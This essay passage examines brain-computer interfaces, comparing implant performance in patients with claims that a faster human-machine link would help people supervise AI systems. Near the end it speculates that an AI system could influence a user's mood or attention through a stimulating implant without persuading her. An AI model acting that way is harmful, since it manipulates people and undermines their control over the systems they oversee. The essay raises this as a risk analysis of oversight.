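That calculation treats every joint as independent and every tenth of a second as a new choice. Most of a walker's movements follow from a few decisions and many practised reflexes, so the true figure is lower. The calculation also gives little support to Musk's case, because supervising an AI system doesn't involve walking.

Jiang raises the harder question of whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the head. The tasks on the list can't rule this out, because they measure thought only through what people eventually do. Nobody has measured such a stream. Even if it ran ten times faster than behaviour, it would carry about 100 bits a second, which would be a useful gain but far below a megabit. At one bit a character, a megabit a second would be 200,000 words, or about two novels, every second.

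An implant may need to be very capable to read even a slow stream of decisions. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle compares this to a speed camera. The police need only a few characters from a number plate, but the camera must photograph the plate in high resolution for those characters to be legible. Extra electrodes may therefore make an implant more accurate without making its user think faster.

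### What patients have achieved

The best results on speech come from a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. In 2023 he joined BrainGate2, an academic trial registered on ClinicalTrials.gov. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls speech, with wires that pass through the skin. When he tries to speak, software estimates which sounds he intends, and a language model converts them into the most likely words.

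*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participant used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. Over nearly two years he communicated almost two million words, talked with family and friends, and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set it up.

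He averaged 56 words a minute, but not with word accuracy above 99 per cent. In tests where he copied sentences, he passed 99 per cent only when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. He found it less tiring to move his face silently, which was faster but less accurate. In daily use he marked 53 per cent of sentences as exactly right and corrected another 13 per cent. He rated 26 per cent as mostly correct, and the remaining 8 per cent or so were wrong.

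The table compares his results with two earlier ones from *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, and with healthy people. The last column uses Zheng and Meister's figure of 5 bits a word and ignores errors, so it makes the less accurate systems look better than they are.

| Who and how | Words a minute | Words wrong | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier speech implant, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 | 23.8 per cent | 5.2 |
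| Earlier speech implant with a talking avatar | 78 | 25 per cent | 6.5 |
| Man with ALS, copying aloud | 31 | Under 1 per cent | 2.6 |
| Man with ALS, copying silently | 50 | 3.5 per cent | 4.1 |
| Man with ALS, daily use | 56 | Rated by sentence only | 4.7 |
| Expert typist | 120 | Not compared | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | Not compared | 13 |

Brain implants have mostly improved on the earlier systems in accuracy and independence. Communicating at 56 words a minute restored much of ordinary life for a man who could no longer make himself understood. But a healthy person using the same implant instead of her voice would talk at about a third of her normal speed.

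Cursor control comes closer to able-bodied performance. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* reports that the same man averaged 2.9 bits a second and hit the right target 93 per cent of the time. Neuralink says that several of its participants have reached 8 to 10 bits a second, which it gives as the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse, and that one passed 10 in his first week. It also says that others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

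Tests of cursor control do not all measure the same thing. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reported only about 5 to 6 bits a second for an ordinary mouse and less than 0.5 for a device worn outside the skull. Neuralink's own figures suggest that an implant can match a mouse on some tests, but independent researchers would have to give patients and healthy people the same test to confirm this.

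### Where the companies stand

Neuralink had implanted its device in 21 people by late January 2026 and is running trials in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. One trial aims to restore speech. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, an enthusiast magazine's summary of the company's announcements, adds that no health authority has approved the device for sale. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reported that Musk promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery during 2026.

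In Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, some of the implant's threads pulled back from his brain. Musk later said that only about 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes were working. According to Neuralink, changes made after this improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. The company also says it has recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device.

Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, wants to avoid placing anything in brain tissue. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million and plans to use molecules instead of electrodes, with ultrasound carrying the signals. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) quotes the company as thinking "in decades rather than years". In October a smaller company, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery, as Constantin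 (2026) reports in *'The pieces are finally in place'*. If either approach worked, it would remove much of Bostrom's objection about surgery, but not his other objections.

According to Fortune, Musk said in the podcast interview that Neuralink might consider augmenting healthy people once thousands of patients had used implants for years and the risks had proved low. But he hopes to let patients communicate faster than healthy people do.

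### Would a faster link preserve control?

An implant can increase a patient's control over her own life. Zheng and Meister suggest that most paralysed people could direct a robot with a few spoken words and leave the details to it. Angle objects that this makes the person a passenger, and that people want to do things themselves as well as have them done. He has a commercial interest in implants, but his objection is fair, and it also applies to healthy people who delegate more and more to machines.

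Stopping an AI system takes a single bit, which a button can send. The more common problem is that supervisors don't know when to press it, as in Wiener's warning about operators who understand too late. An implant would help with this only if it improved their understanding, and none of the clinical studies measured that.

The link also puts software between what a person means to say and the words that come out. Suppose a patient means "can't", and her brain signals fit "can't" twice as well as "can", but the language model rates "can" as five times as likely in that sentence. The software multiplies the two ratios, which favours "can" by five to two, and outputs the opposite of what she meant. The man with ALS could see each sentence and correct it. At hundreds of words a second nobody could do that, so the user would have to trust the software to choose the right words.

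Jiang therefore separates what a device can record, what software can decode from it, and what a person confirms as her own statement. A powerful implant might pick up a word she considered and rejected, or a feeling she had not yet noticed. That could make predictions faster, but a prediction she hasn't approved is not her decision. Each confirmation takes time, so an employer would have a reason to drop it, just as a firm has a reason to drop human review.

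Devices that send signals into the brain raise a more direct worry. Doctors already use electrical stimulation to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and artificial touch has helped patients control a robotic arm. Speech implants do not yet send signals into the brain, but if future ones did, an AI system might influence a person's mood or attention without persuading her. She can close a chatbot or argue with it, but she might not recognise a stimulated feeling as coming from outside. This is speculation about devices that do not exist, though AI systems are already very persuasive through text alone.

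Dependence on the supplier is a more immediate problem. Zheng and Meister describe patients who received implants to restore their sight, remained legally blind, and still have the hardware in their eyes after the main manufacturers went out of business. A person who relied on an implant to think or work would be in a worse position, because the company could change the software, raise the price or switch the implant off. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs and is also its partner, so one group of companies could end up supplying both the AI and the link through which people were supposed to control it. The open-source designs Buterin prefers would reduce this risk but would not make an implant easier to remove.

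The safest device for keeping the user in control would therefore only read brain signals, wait for her confirmation before acting, and leave her able to work without it. The man with ALS has something close to this, but such a design gives up most of the speed that Musk wants.

### What trials in patients cannot tell us

These trials are very small. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, found 15 studies of implants that record from inside the brain's outer layer, covering 29 cases in total. The best speech result comes from one man who used his system for up to 19 hours at a time and may have been unusually well suited to it.

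Small samples provide little evidence about rare harms. If 21 people have had no serious event, the true risk could still be as high as 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A company would need about 3,000 people without a serious event to show that the risk was below one in a thousand. Many patients with few alternatives would accept a risk that no healthy office worker should. Most of Neuralink's participants have also had their implants for less than two years, so problems that take a decade to develop would not have appeared yet.

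A patient's improvement is also weak evidence of how much a healthy person could gain, because the implant bypasses nerve or muscle damage that a healthy person does not have. Patients in these trials mostly try to say or do things they have already decided on, so their results do not show whether a faster link would help anyone make better decisions.

Researchers could test part of Musk's argument without surgery by asking healthy people to supervise an AI system and randomly assigning them to reply by slow typing, fast typing or speech. Their output would range from perhaps 40 to 160 words a minute. If the faster groups caught no more of the system's mistakes, there would be little reason to expect an implant to help. If they caught many more, that would be the first direct evidence for a wider channel between people and machines, and most people could start by using speech instead of an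 implant.
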